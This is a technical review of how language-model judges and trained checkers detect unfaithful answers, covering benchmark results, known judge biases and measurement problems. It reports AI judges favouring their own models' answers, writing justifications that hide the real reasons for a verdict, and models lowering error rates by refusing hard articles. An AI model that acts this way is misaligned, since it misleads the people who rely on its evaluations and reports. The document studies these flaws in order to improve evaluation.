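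On FaithBench, the o3-mini judge missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. It was much less reliable on the cases the main test left out, flagging only 34 of the 84 summaries with benign additions, all of which are errors under a strict standard of faithfulness. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable cases as unfaithful, the judge's balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the same model without examples. Asking for a separate "benign" label didn't help, because the judge applied it correctly to only 10 of the 84.

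In an example from Tamber and colleagues, FaithJudge flags small differences between an article and a summary of it by the model Grok 3. The article describes a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic" and mentions "no reports of casualties" from an earlier explosion at the plant. The summary drops both qualifications, and FaithJudge flags each omission. It also flags the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because the plant had only been planned for that city. This last flag is debatable, since the article itself describes the government's decision to "relocate" the factory.

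Recall rose as the judge received more examples, while false alarms increased only slightly. The improvement has two plausible explanations. Models that summarise the same article may make the same mistakes, so the judge can recognise an error that someone has already marked. The examples also show how strict the annotators were, which a general instruction can't convey as precisely. Labelled summaries of other articles would provide only the second kind of help, so a test with them could separate the two effects.

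FaithJudge needs labelled answers for every source. That is practical for a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same articles. A company whose customers ask new questions about new documents has no such labels, and if it had people to produce them, they could check the answers directly. Labelling mistakes can also mislead the judge, and Tamber and colleagues found some in FaithBench.

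The method does seem to rank models better. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs. FaithJudge ordered six of these pairs differently from the ranking based on human labels of all kinds, while Vectara's leaderboard, which then used HHEM, ordered 16 differently. Random ordering would get about 22 wrong.

### Using several judges

Several judges can vote on each answer, but this works only if they are about equally good. On FaithBench, a vote among o3-mini and three weaker models had a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, below the 84.0% of o3-mini alone. When the other voters were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the majority vote scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than o3-mini alone on three of four datasets and 1.6 points lower on the fourth.

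In FACTS Grounding, each judge marks every answer as accurate or not, without a vote among the judges. The tested model's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over the judges. Averaging can't correct a wrong verdict on a particular answer, but it is meant to limit the influence of any one judge, since models tend to favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own writing 3.23% higher on average.

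The judges also differ in how strict they are. In the first version of the leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to the public questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 82% and GPT-4o passed 67%. In Tamber and colleagues' tests with FaithJudge, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 6% of 511 responses by o3-mini, o3-mini itself flagged 13% and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 18%. But all three judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so such scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is wrong.

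FACTS Grounding checks separately for evasive answers and counts them as inaccurate. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to almost any bad financial report, but it doesn't answer a user who asked why the results were bad. In the first version, an answer was disqualified only if all three judges agreed, and disqualifying these answers lowered average scores by less than three points.

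### FACTS Grounding since December 2025

The second version, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps the 1,719 prompts of the first but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 74.2%, followed by the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%) and GPT-5 (69.6%), then Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%).

Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful answers. Both new judges scored about 65% on the 320 labelled answers, while the three old ones scored 53% to 60% with the old prompt. In terms of errors caught, the reported figures work out as follows:

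| Judge | Unfaithful answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

More than half of each judge's flags were wrong. Passing every answer would have caught no errors, but its accuracy would have been 79%, higher than GPT-5's 72% or Gemini's 76%.

These errors also distort the leaderboard scores. On average, the two judges passed 78% of the faithful answers and 42% of the unfaithful ones. If they did the same for every model, a model whose answers were all faithful would score 78%, and one whose answers were all unfaithful would score 42%. A real difference of ten points between two models would shrink to less than four. The rates must vary between models, since OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 29%, and disqualified answers also lower scores. Still, a score of 74% doesn't mean that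 a quarter of the model's answers were unfaithful.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's main leaderboard uses the paid version of HHEM instead of an LLM judge. Vectara switched to its current, larger set of articles in late 2025 and found much higher error rates than on the old set of 1,000. About half the new articles are technically complex, such as a manual for an electronic device.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 looked much better on the FACTS Grounding leaderboard, where both were among the top four.

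The task may be part of the reason. Vectara asks for a summary no longer than a fifth of the article and tells the model not to infer anything, so even a valid inference like answer D breaks the instructions. FACTS Grounding requires long answers to specific requests and penalises vague answers. Vectara leaves refusals out of the error rate and reports them separately, so a model can lower its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara's list of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

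Vectara also runs a smaller leaderboard based on FaithJudge, with o3-mini as the judge. In Tamber and colleagues' later results, hallucination rates ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen 2.5 72B. All these scores are from 2025 and don't cover models released in 2026.

### Models trained to judge

Some language models fall between a prompted judge and a classifier like HHEM because their developers have trained them further to judge faithfulness. Lynx, from the company Patronus AI, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that writes out its reasoning and then gives a pass or fail. IBM's Granite Guardian answers yes or no to whether a response has a given fault, such as lacking support in the source. The probability of its "yes" can serve as a graded score. Anyone can download both models, so a company can check answers against confidential documents without sending them to an outside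 provider.

Training a model for checking matters most when the model is small. In Tamber and colleagues' comparison on four datasets, the 7B version of MiniCheck, a language model trained for checking, had an average balanced accuracy of 73.5% on whole summaries. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, general models of about the same size, reached 65.7% and 58.6%, each with the better of the two whole-summary prompts. GPT-4o was at most four points better than MiniCheck. On FaithBench, one of the four datasets, MiniCheck's accuracy was close to chance.

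### Cost and delay

A single judge call is cheap, and even RT4CHART, which makes several calls per answer, costs only about a cent per answer. The costs add up in large evaluations. FACTS Grounding needs nearly 7,000 calls to score one model, because two judges each check support and evasiveness separately. FaithJudge's prompts are also longer than usual, because each includes up to nine other summaries with their annotations.

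Vectara, which sells a competing checker, argues that LLM judges are too slow for products that have to respond quickly. Their speed depends largely on how much text they write. Under the FACTS format, the judge repeats every sentence of the answer and adds a rationale and usually an excerpt, so its output is longer than the answer. If it writes at the same speed as the model that wrote the answer, the user waits more than twice as long for a checked answer as for an unchecked one. A one-word verdict avoids most of this delay, but it gives the user no evidence to inspect.

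## Systematic errors of language-model judges

An LLM judge can repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, depending on what it learned in training, who wrote the answer or how the answer is worded. Such errors can cause the judge to miss a whole class of unfaithful answers, or to favour one system over another in a comparison.

### When the judge's knowledge overrides the text

Suppose a judge learned in training that adult tickets to the museum cost €14, but the source notice lists them at €12. The judge should pass "Adult tickets cost €12" and flag "Adult tickets cost €14". If it relies on its parametric knowledge, it raises a false alarm on the first answer and misses the error in the second. It is then checking whether the answer is factual instead of whether it is faithful to the notice.

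Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges for this error in *Judging Against the Reference*. Each judge had to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, which the test counts as correct. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For example, on a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced "Shere Khan" with "Bing Russell". A judge that follows its instructions should then accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

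The table shows results on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each swapped reference was a random answer of the same type. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts answers that match the swapped reference | Rejects answers that conflict with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
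| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3, 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

As a judge, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, which would mean false alarms in source checking. The small Qwen 3 model accepted 76% of the answers that were true but conflicted with the reference, which would mean missed errors.

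Most judges had their largest drops on SciQ. On the other three sets of questions, GPT-4o lost 27 to 37 points when the references were swapped at random. When GPT-5 wrote plausible wrong references instead, GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points across the four sets.

Larger models were not reliably better. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 lost 24 points under random swaps and the 32B version lost 30. Reasoning models did better. The ordinary 30B version of Qwen 3 lost 29 points, while the reasoning version lost 7. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set. Its results suggest that a strong model can largely avoid the problem, at least on this task, although Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of current judges.

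### Is belief really the cause?

A judge might reject "Bing Russell" simply because the reference is absurd. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether the judge's own belief matters, taking its belief to be the answer it gives when asked the question directly. They selected questions on which this answer differed from the original reference and used it as the new reference. The gap between original and swapped references nearly disappeared, so the judges can follow a changed reference when it agrees with what they learned.

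This result is not clear-cut. On these questions, the original reference, not the swapped one, conflicts with the judge's belief, so if belief had a strong effect, the judge should have been more accurate after the swap. Perhaps the beliefs were weak, or the two answers were often close in meaning. In one example, the original reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer is "secularism".

Two other findings also suggest that the judge's prior knowledge plays a role. Swapping in a famous person caused larger drops than swapping in an obscure one, and drops were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The second finding is mildly reassuring for RAG, because people often use it to supply recent information, about which a judge is less likely to have strong prior knowledge.

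### What prompting can do about it

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o. These are the accuracy gaps between original and swapped references, in percentage points, so smaller is better.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| "Use only the reference" | 22.5 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
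| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 8.1 | 17.8 |

Instructing the model to rely only on the reference helped in every case, but most of the gap remained. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible references and hurt with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases that GPT-4o had judged correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. In all 50, the model used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the correct answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the matching answer as incorrect. Switching to GPT-5 reduced the gap far more than any of these prompts did.

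### From reference answers to source documents

All these judges compared an answer with a short reference answer, so applying the results to source checking is an inference. Lee and colleagues note that they did not test summarisation or fact verification. A full document might influence a judge more than a name alone, since it can explain a surprising fact and repeat it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Task Matters*. They found that repeating a passage made models rely on it more when answering questions.

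One test used GPT-4o to judge 50 answers against reference answers. One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home. According to the source passage, they can, with sandpaper and motor oil, and the answer under test repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the answer agreed with the reference answer, "Yes". Users might well want a warning about such advice, but it should be separate from the faithfulness score.

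GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The humans agreed with each other at 0.90. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 50 answers.

Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may be worse judges in this respect. Part of their evidence comes from a test in which models had to answer from their own knowledge. When a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89% to 34%, the steepest drop of any model they tested. But it seems to have followed the passage too readily, which is the opposite of the error discussed here. In a closer test, GPT-5.2 had to answer only from a passage, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed with it.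 Both tests measure question answering rather than judging. The results for GPT-5 as a judge are more relevant and point the other way, though they come from an earlier version and the simpler task of comparing two short texts.

### Filling gaps in the source

More direct evidence comes from tests in which a model decides whether one text entails another. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, replaced the first text in each pair with a random statement about the same people or things. In one altered pair, the model must decide whether "George Bush resided in Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The first statement does not entail the second, but a model may answer yes because it learned in training that the second is true.

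The three models in the study were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly judge that one statement entailed another when they had separately judged the second statement to be true. About 10% of the altered pairs were real entailments, so some of the answers counted as mistakes were correct. The models, which include GPT-3.5, are also old. Still, the experiment measures whether a model judges a statement to be true separately from whether it judges the statement to be supported, which most tests of judges do not.

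*InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on claims that need several pieces of evidence. Each checker received either all the necessary evidence or only part of it. When the evidence is partial, the correct verdict is that it does not support the claim. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on claims from elementary science and from Wikipedia.

| Checker | Science, all evidence | Science, part missing | Wikipedia, all evidence | Wikipedia, part missing |
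|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 87.1% | 79.4% | 54.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% | 68.4% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 16.8% | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 67.9% | 44.2% | 97.2% |

When part of the evidence was missing, GPT-4o accepted about 66% of the science claims but only 15% of the Wikipedia claims. This fits the idea that judges fill gaps in the evidence with what they learned in training, which for every large model includes elementary science. In one example, Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the claim that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer, although the only evidence left was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.

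However, some of the missing evidence is trivial. The full evidence for the same claim includes the statement that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place, which a reader would hardly need spelled out. The judges may also differ in general strictness, as well as in how much they use their own knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught nearly all the gaps in the Wikipedia evidence but also rejected more than half of the fully supported claims.

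Adding the entailment model's verdict to the judge's prompt was a limited remedy because it had the same trade-off. It made the judges better at detecting missing evidence but worse at accepting complete evidence. This may still be worthwhile for a company that cares more about missed errors than about false alarms.

Training may work better than prompting. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that current fact-checking models often keep their verdict after the supporting evidence is removed. It proposes training a model on each claim both with and without the evidence, so that it learns to change its verdict when the evidence is missing. MiniCheck's training data similarly includes pairs of documents that differ by one sentence needed to support the claim.

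Tests with altered evidence contain labelling errors. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), human annotators reviewed 100 passages that GPT-4o had helped to alter and found that 88 matched their labels. In the other 12, a judge that seems to ignore the evidence may be right.

### Favouring its own answers

Self-preference, or self-bias, is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because if GPT-4o gives its own answers the highest scores, they may be the best ones. Even if it scores them higher than human raters do, it may be more generous than people to every model.

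Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with both problems by fitting a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes to a score. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = *a* + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge's own model wrote the answer) + *λ* (if a related model wrote it) + error

The term *a* measures how generous the judge is in general, and *β* measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. *γ* is the bonus for its own answers, and *λ* is the bonus for answers from other models in the same family. Suppose *a* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, and people rate two answers at 0.5 each. The judge then gives an answer from a model outside its family 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

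In one study, nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated every answer on six qualities, including faithfulness. The nine models then judged the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference.

The self-preference bonuses are small, but good models score so closely that a bonus could determine which one ranks first. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the bonus.

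**The pattern was different for faithfulness.** Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on this quality than on others. Llama 3 8B was strongly biased against its own answers, rating them less faithful than people did. The GPT and Claude judges did not stand out, and their clearest bias was on logical correctness. So not every judge overrates the faithfulness of its own model's answers. The study defines faithfulness as reflecting the input without adding unrelated information, which fits unsupported additions better than contradictions.

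The human ratings are a weak point. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most answers received high scores, so much of that agreement could be chance. Agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If the human scores don't reflect real differences in quality, the regression can attribute those differences to bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this by replacing the human scores with scores from unrelated models, and the main results stayed similar. That makes human error a less likely explanation, though judges from different companies may share some preferences.

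They recommend subtracting the estimated bonus from the judge's scores, or using judges from several model families when no human ratings are available. Subtraction can correct a model's average score, but it can't identify which answers the judge wrongly passed.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses other judges to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. When a judge prefers its own summary to another model's, the preference counts as unjustified if a group of other judges prefers the other summary. This requires no human ratings, but it assumes the other judges are right. The paper proposes reducing the bias by changing the judge's activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

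Judges may also prefer machine-written text in general. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 verdicts on pairs of summaries, one by a person and one by a model. All but one of the judges preferred the model's summary more strongly when the two summaries shared less wording, even when a small model had written it. The model's summary may be better, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. For checking answers against their source, the finding matters mainly when a company wants to compare the error rates of people and models.

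### Explanations that fit the verdict

A language-model judge can reach a verdict for one reason and then write a plausible justification that gives a different one. Users who read this justification may trust the verdict more than they should.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for such rationalised verdicts in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged which of two summaries of the same document was better and explained its choice. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither had a real advantage. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges. Since the texts stayed the same, these changes should not have affected the verdicts.

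With a plain prompt and no labels, the judges almost never declared a tie, although they were allowed to. They chose a winner between two equivalent summaries and gave reasons for the choice, which was the clearest sign of rationalisation.

Labels also affected the verdicts. When researchers told judges that had seen swapped labels what the original ones were, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Some verdicts may have changed simply because the researchers asked again, but verdicts based on the texts should have stayed the same.

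The evidence from the judges' explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues took the cases where the labels left the verdict unchanged and used embeddings to test whether each explanation was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time, which they treat as strong alignment, although it is less than half. They also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this would require a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

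The best remedy in the study changes the order of work:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary, with quotations as evidence, and gives no verdict.
2. It scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer edit.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

With this procedure, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases and changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after learning the original labels. Part of this stability comes from the ties, since a judge that has declared a tie is less likely to change its verdict when the labels change. The study reports no confidence intervals, and its judges are small models that compared overall quality, so the figures may not apply to a strong judge of faithfulness. But the procedure is easy to adapt. A prompt can have the judge give the relevant source excerpts before the label, whereas the FACTS format puts the label first.

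### Confident wording and length

The same study tested whether style alone could sway a judge. In one test, the researchers padded a summary with redundant text, and in another they made its tone more assertive without changing the facts.

| Prompt | Shift towards the padded summary | Shift towards the assertive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 to 11 points | 4 to 11 points |
| List of criteria | 9 to 14 points | 8 to 14 points |
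| Evidence first | 0 to 2 points | 0 to 2 points |

Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them *more* sensitive to style. A likely reason is that a judge can score padding as completeness and an assertive tone as accuracy. The judges' explanations often included praise for the feature that the researchers had added.

By contrast, LLM judges marked down expressions of uncertainty in an earlier study that Tapwal and colleagues cite, although people did not. If the notice reads "The museum may close on Mondays", a judge that favors confident statements tends to favor an answer that drops the "may", even though that answer is unfaithful. Models already tend to overstate certainty in this way when they paraphrase. Neither study tested this case directly, so it is unknown how often the preference changes a verdict on faithfulness.

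The evidence on length is mixed. Judges in *Play Favorites* gave longer answers higher scores on every quality, including faithfulness, but this association practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Judges therefore seem to reward length in ordinary answers about as much as people do, either because longer answers are better or because people share the bias. In the padding test, longer answers were not better because the extra text added nothing, yet the small judges still responded to length alone.

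Longer answers should be more likely to fail a faithfulness check, because every added statement is another chance for an error. A judge that rewards length would therefore be too lenient with the answers that most need checking. Judging each sentence separately should reduce this problem, because padding one sentence doesn't make the next one look better.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

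Running a judge several times and taking a majority vote removes most random errors. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time, independently on each run, a majority of five runs is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the judge is always wrong on the same 20% of answers, voting leaves the error rate at 20%. Voting can also increase errors. On an answer that the judge gets wrong in 70% of runs, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time.

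The same holds for scores. If each score is off by a constant bias *b* plus random noise with variance σ², the average of *n* independent runs has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Lee and colleagues applied voting to GPT-4o's step-by-step verdicts. With random swaps, voting barely changed the gap between original and swapped references, which went from 40.3 to 42.7 points on NQ-Open and from 66.2 to 65.4 on SciQ. With plausible swaps on SciQ, the gap fell from 17.8 to 11.8 points. Voting probably helps when the judge sometimes follows the reference and sometimes its own knowledge, and fails when it follows its own knowledge nearly every time.

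Using different models as judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. A panel of models from several companies can reduce self-preference, because each judge favours different answers. Errors that come from the judges' own knowledge are harder to reduce, since models learn many of the same facts. On SciQ, 11 of the 13 judges lost 40 points or more when the reference answers were randomly swapped. Llama 3.3 wrongly rejected 70% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, GPT-4o rejected 86% and Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 53%. Even if their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of the three would wrongly reject 79%, which is more than their average.

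Agreement between runs or judges is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right. A more informative test is to alter a few source documents so that they contradict common knowledge and see whether the judge's verdicts change to match.

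## How accurate the checkers are, and how that is measured

A checker's measured accuracy depends partly on the test set. The table, from the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, gives the balanced accuracy of four checkers on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The three general language models received the same step-by-step prompt.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
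| MiniCheck, 7B version | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

Each of the three general models scores highest on at least one set. MiniCheck scores about 79% on three sets and 56% on the fourth.

Belikova and Rykov therefore treat a score as a property of a checker and a test set together. In simplified form, the score of a checker *d* on a test set *B* is

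*S*(*d*; *B*) = average over *B* of μ(Π(*d*(source, answer)), label)

Here Π turns the checker's output into the same form as the labels, for example by applying a threshold, and μ measures how well the result matches the label. Everything except *d* can change with the test set. Belikova and Rykov compare test sets by where the errors came from, what the labels distinguish and which unit receives a score.

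If every error has the same "hallucinated" label, two checkers could have the same F1 even though one misses every contradiction and the other misses every unsupported addition. RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from "baseless" additions, and evident cases of each from subtle ones.

Labels also depend on each dataset's conventions. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models describe restaurants from data records. If a record's Wi-Fi field is empty, an answer that says the restaurant has no Wi-Fi counts as an error. A checker that treats an empty field as "no" loses points, even if it handles ordinary text well.

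### Scoring answers, claims or words

Suppose the annotator marked "cost €21" in answer B, "Adult tickets cost €21", and a checker highlights only "€21". The checker scores 0% on a measure that requires identical boundaries, and 55% on an F1 based on shared characters, like the one used for LettuceDetect. Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that gives full credit when the highlighted words lie inside the marked ones.

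One study compared ways to score how well a checker marks errors, using 154 model outputs that several people had annotated. It treated one person's marks as the checker's and the others' as the correct answer. When the correct answer was the text that most of the others had marked, F1 was 29% for identical boundaries and 65% for shared characters. When it was all the text that anyone else had marked, F1 fell to 7% for identical boundaries and 57% for shared characters, while the study's own measure rose from 41% to 75%. The study also tested an obvious weakness of its measure, which gives 100% to a checker that highlights one character inside each error.

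### Prompted errors and natural errors

HaluEval has 30,000 errors that ChatGPT wrote on request, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summaries. For question answering, Li and colleagues described several kinds of error, such as misunderstanding the question or answering too generally. One question is about the political party of the man who opened a spa centre, where the right answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's wrong answer is "Labour Party".

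The prompt allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, so length can reveal which answer is wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone is a strong signal of hallucination and that this also holds for HaluEval. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses 15,443 pairs of answers about financial documents, in which the hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0.

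*PARALLAX* (2026) tested how much the wording of the answers reveals by itself, using a baseline that had only embeddings of the answers. The baseline scored 0.98 out of 1 on HaluEval and 0.71 on a medical test set. *The Illusion of Progress* found that length was also informative for answers that models wrote normally, so it is not purely a by-product of prompting. But a checker that relies on length or wording is not comparing the answer with its source, and it may fail when the style of the answers changes.

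RAGTruth contains errors that models made without being asked to. Niu and colleagues gave six models ordinary instructions and collected 17,790 answers, summaries and descriptions of data. Two annotators marked the errors in each. In one example, the source passage says that 3D ultrasounds are best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer wrongly says that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32.

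A newer test set, TRIVIA+, also uses natural errors but has much longer sources. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, took questions and source texts from five existing datasets, covering web searches, Wikipedia, medical documents and reasoning about paragraphs. They built the set in four steps:

1. A large commercial model, which they don't name, answered the questions.
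2. They kept questions where its answer shared few words with the known correct answer, because such answers seemed more likely to contain errors.
3. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered the same questions.
4. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, the last for text that makes no relevant claim.

An answer counts as unfaithful if even one of its sentences contradicts the source or says something the source doesn't mention. For example, a source on the Battle of Gettysburg gives the dates and says that the battle had the most casualties of the war. An answer that adds "over 50,000 casualties" is unfaithful because the source doesn't give that number. Of the 3,224 answers in the finished set, 1,123 (35%) are unfaithful.

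Chen and colleagues compared checkers on HaluEval, the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and TRIVIA+. They fine-tuned one checker, based on Mistral 7B, separately on each dataset's training data, and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a judge. In the table, the shares of unfaithful answers, the results of flagging every answer, and the judge's false positive rates are calculated from their published figures.

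| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 50% | 18% | 35% |
| F1 from flagging every answer | 67% | 31% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned checker, F1 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Fine-tuned checker, AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Judge, F1 | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Judge, recall | 87% | 86% | 82% |
| Judge, false positive rate | 24% | 21% | 29% |

The fine-tuned checker is almost perfect on the prompted errors and much worse on the natural ones. In Chen and colleagues' plot of the examples' embeddings, HaluEval's errors were separate from its correct answers, while the natural errors in the other two sets were mixed in with the faithful answers. Even the lower scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data.

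The checker's F1 is nearly the same on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, but its AUROC is clearly lower on TRIVIA+. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because errors are more common in TRIVIA+, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

The judge's F1 was 21 points lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval because RAGTruth has fewer unfaithful answers, which lowers precision. Its recall was almost the same on both sets, and its false positive rate was slightly lower on RAGTruth. Chen and colleagues take the general drop in F1 as a sign that natural errors are harder to detect, but that doesn't explain the judge's drop. The prompted errors were far easier than natural ones for a checker trained on them, but not for a judge with a general prompt.

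Another method in the study, SelfCheckGPT, did get worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart on RAGTruth. It compares an answer with several others that a model gives to the same question. When Claude supplied the other answers, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.59 on RAGTruth.

The ranking on TRIVIA+ is uncertain. The test set has 645 answers, about 224 of them unfaithful, so the judge's recall has a margin of error of about five points either way. That margin is too wide to establish that a judge with an F1 of 69% is better than a fine-tuned checker with 66%.

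### Longer sources

Sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, while the longest in RAGTruth's question-answering part has about 2,800. Every checker had a lower F1 on sources over 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) than on sources under 1,000 characters. The judge's F1 fell the least, by 9 points, from 71% to 62%. SelfCheckGPT with Claude fell the most, by 23 points, and the fine-tuned checker fell by 22.

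Part of this drop also comes from how often the answers are unfaithful. In TRIVIA+ as a whole, 40% of the answers with short sources are unfaithful, compared with 28% of those with long ones. If the judge had the same recall and false positive rate at every length, this difference alone would lower its F1 by about 9 points, which is its entire loss. The same calculation also gives about 9 points for the fine-tuned checker, but that is only part of its loss, and most of the loss seems to be a real effect of length. The researchers had dropped the longest 16% of examples from its training data, which may have contributed.

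Long sources can also exceed a computer's memory. ReDeEP, a detector that uses signals from inside a language model, ran out of memory on 14% of the TRIVIA+ test answers with one model and 22% with a larger one, even on a 95 GB graphics card. Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5. ReDeEP's AUROC was about 0.60 on TRIVIA+, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 on all of RAGTruth's test answers. The neutral scores must account for some of the gap, since they carry no information.

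### How reliable the human labels are

People also make many mistakes at this task. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were correct about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If three such annotators made independent mistakes, their majority label would be correct about 87% of the time, so even a perfect checker would disagree with about 13% of the labels.

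The study used up to six annotators per answer and removed the least accurate ones partway through, which may have improved the final labels. But agreement corrected for chance was only moderate, at 0.46.

High agreement between annotators does not guarantee complete labels, because both can overlook the same error. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed in 91.8% of cases on whether an answer contained an error, but later work found many errors missing from the labels. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to review RAGTruth's test labels, its output conflicted with about 58% of them, and the corrected set has 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original.

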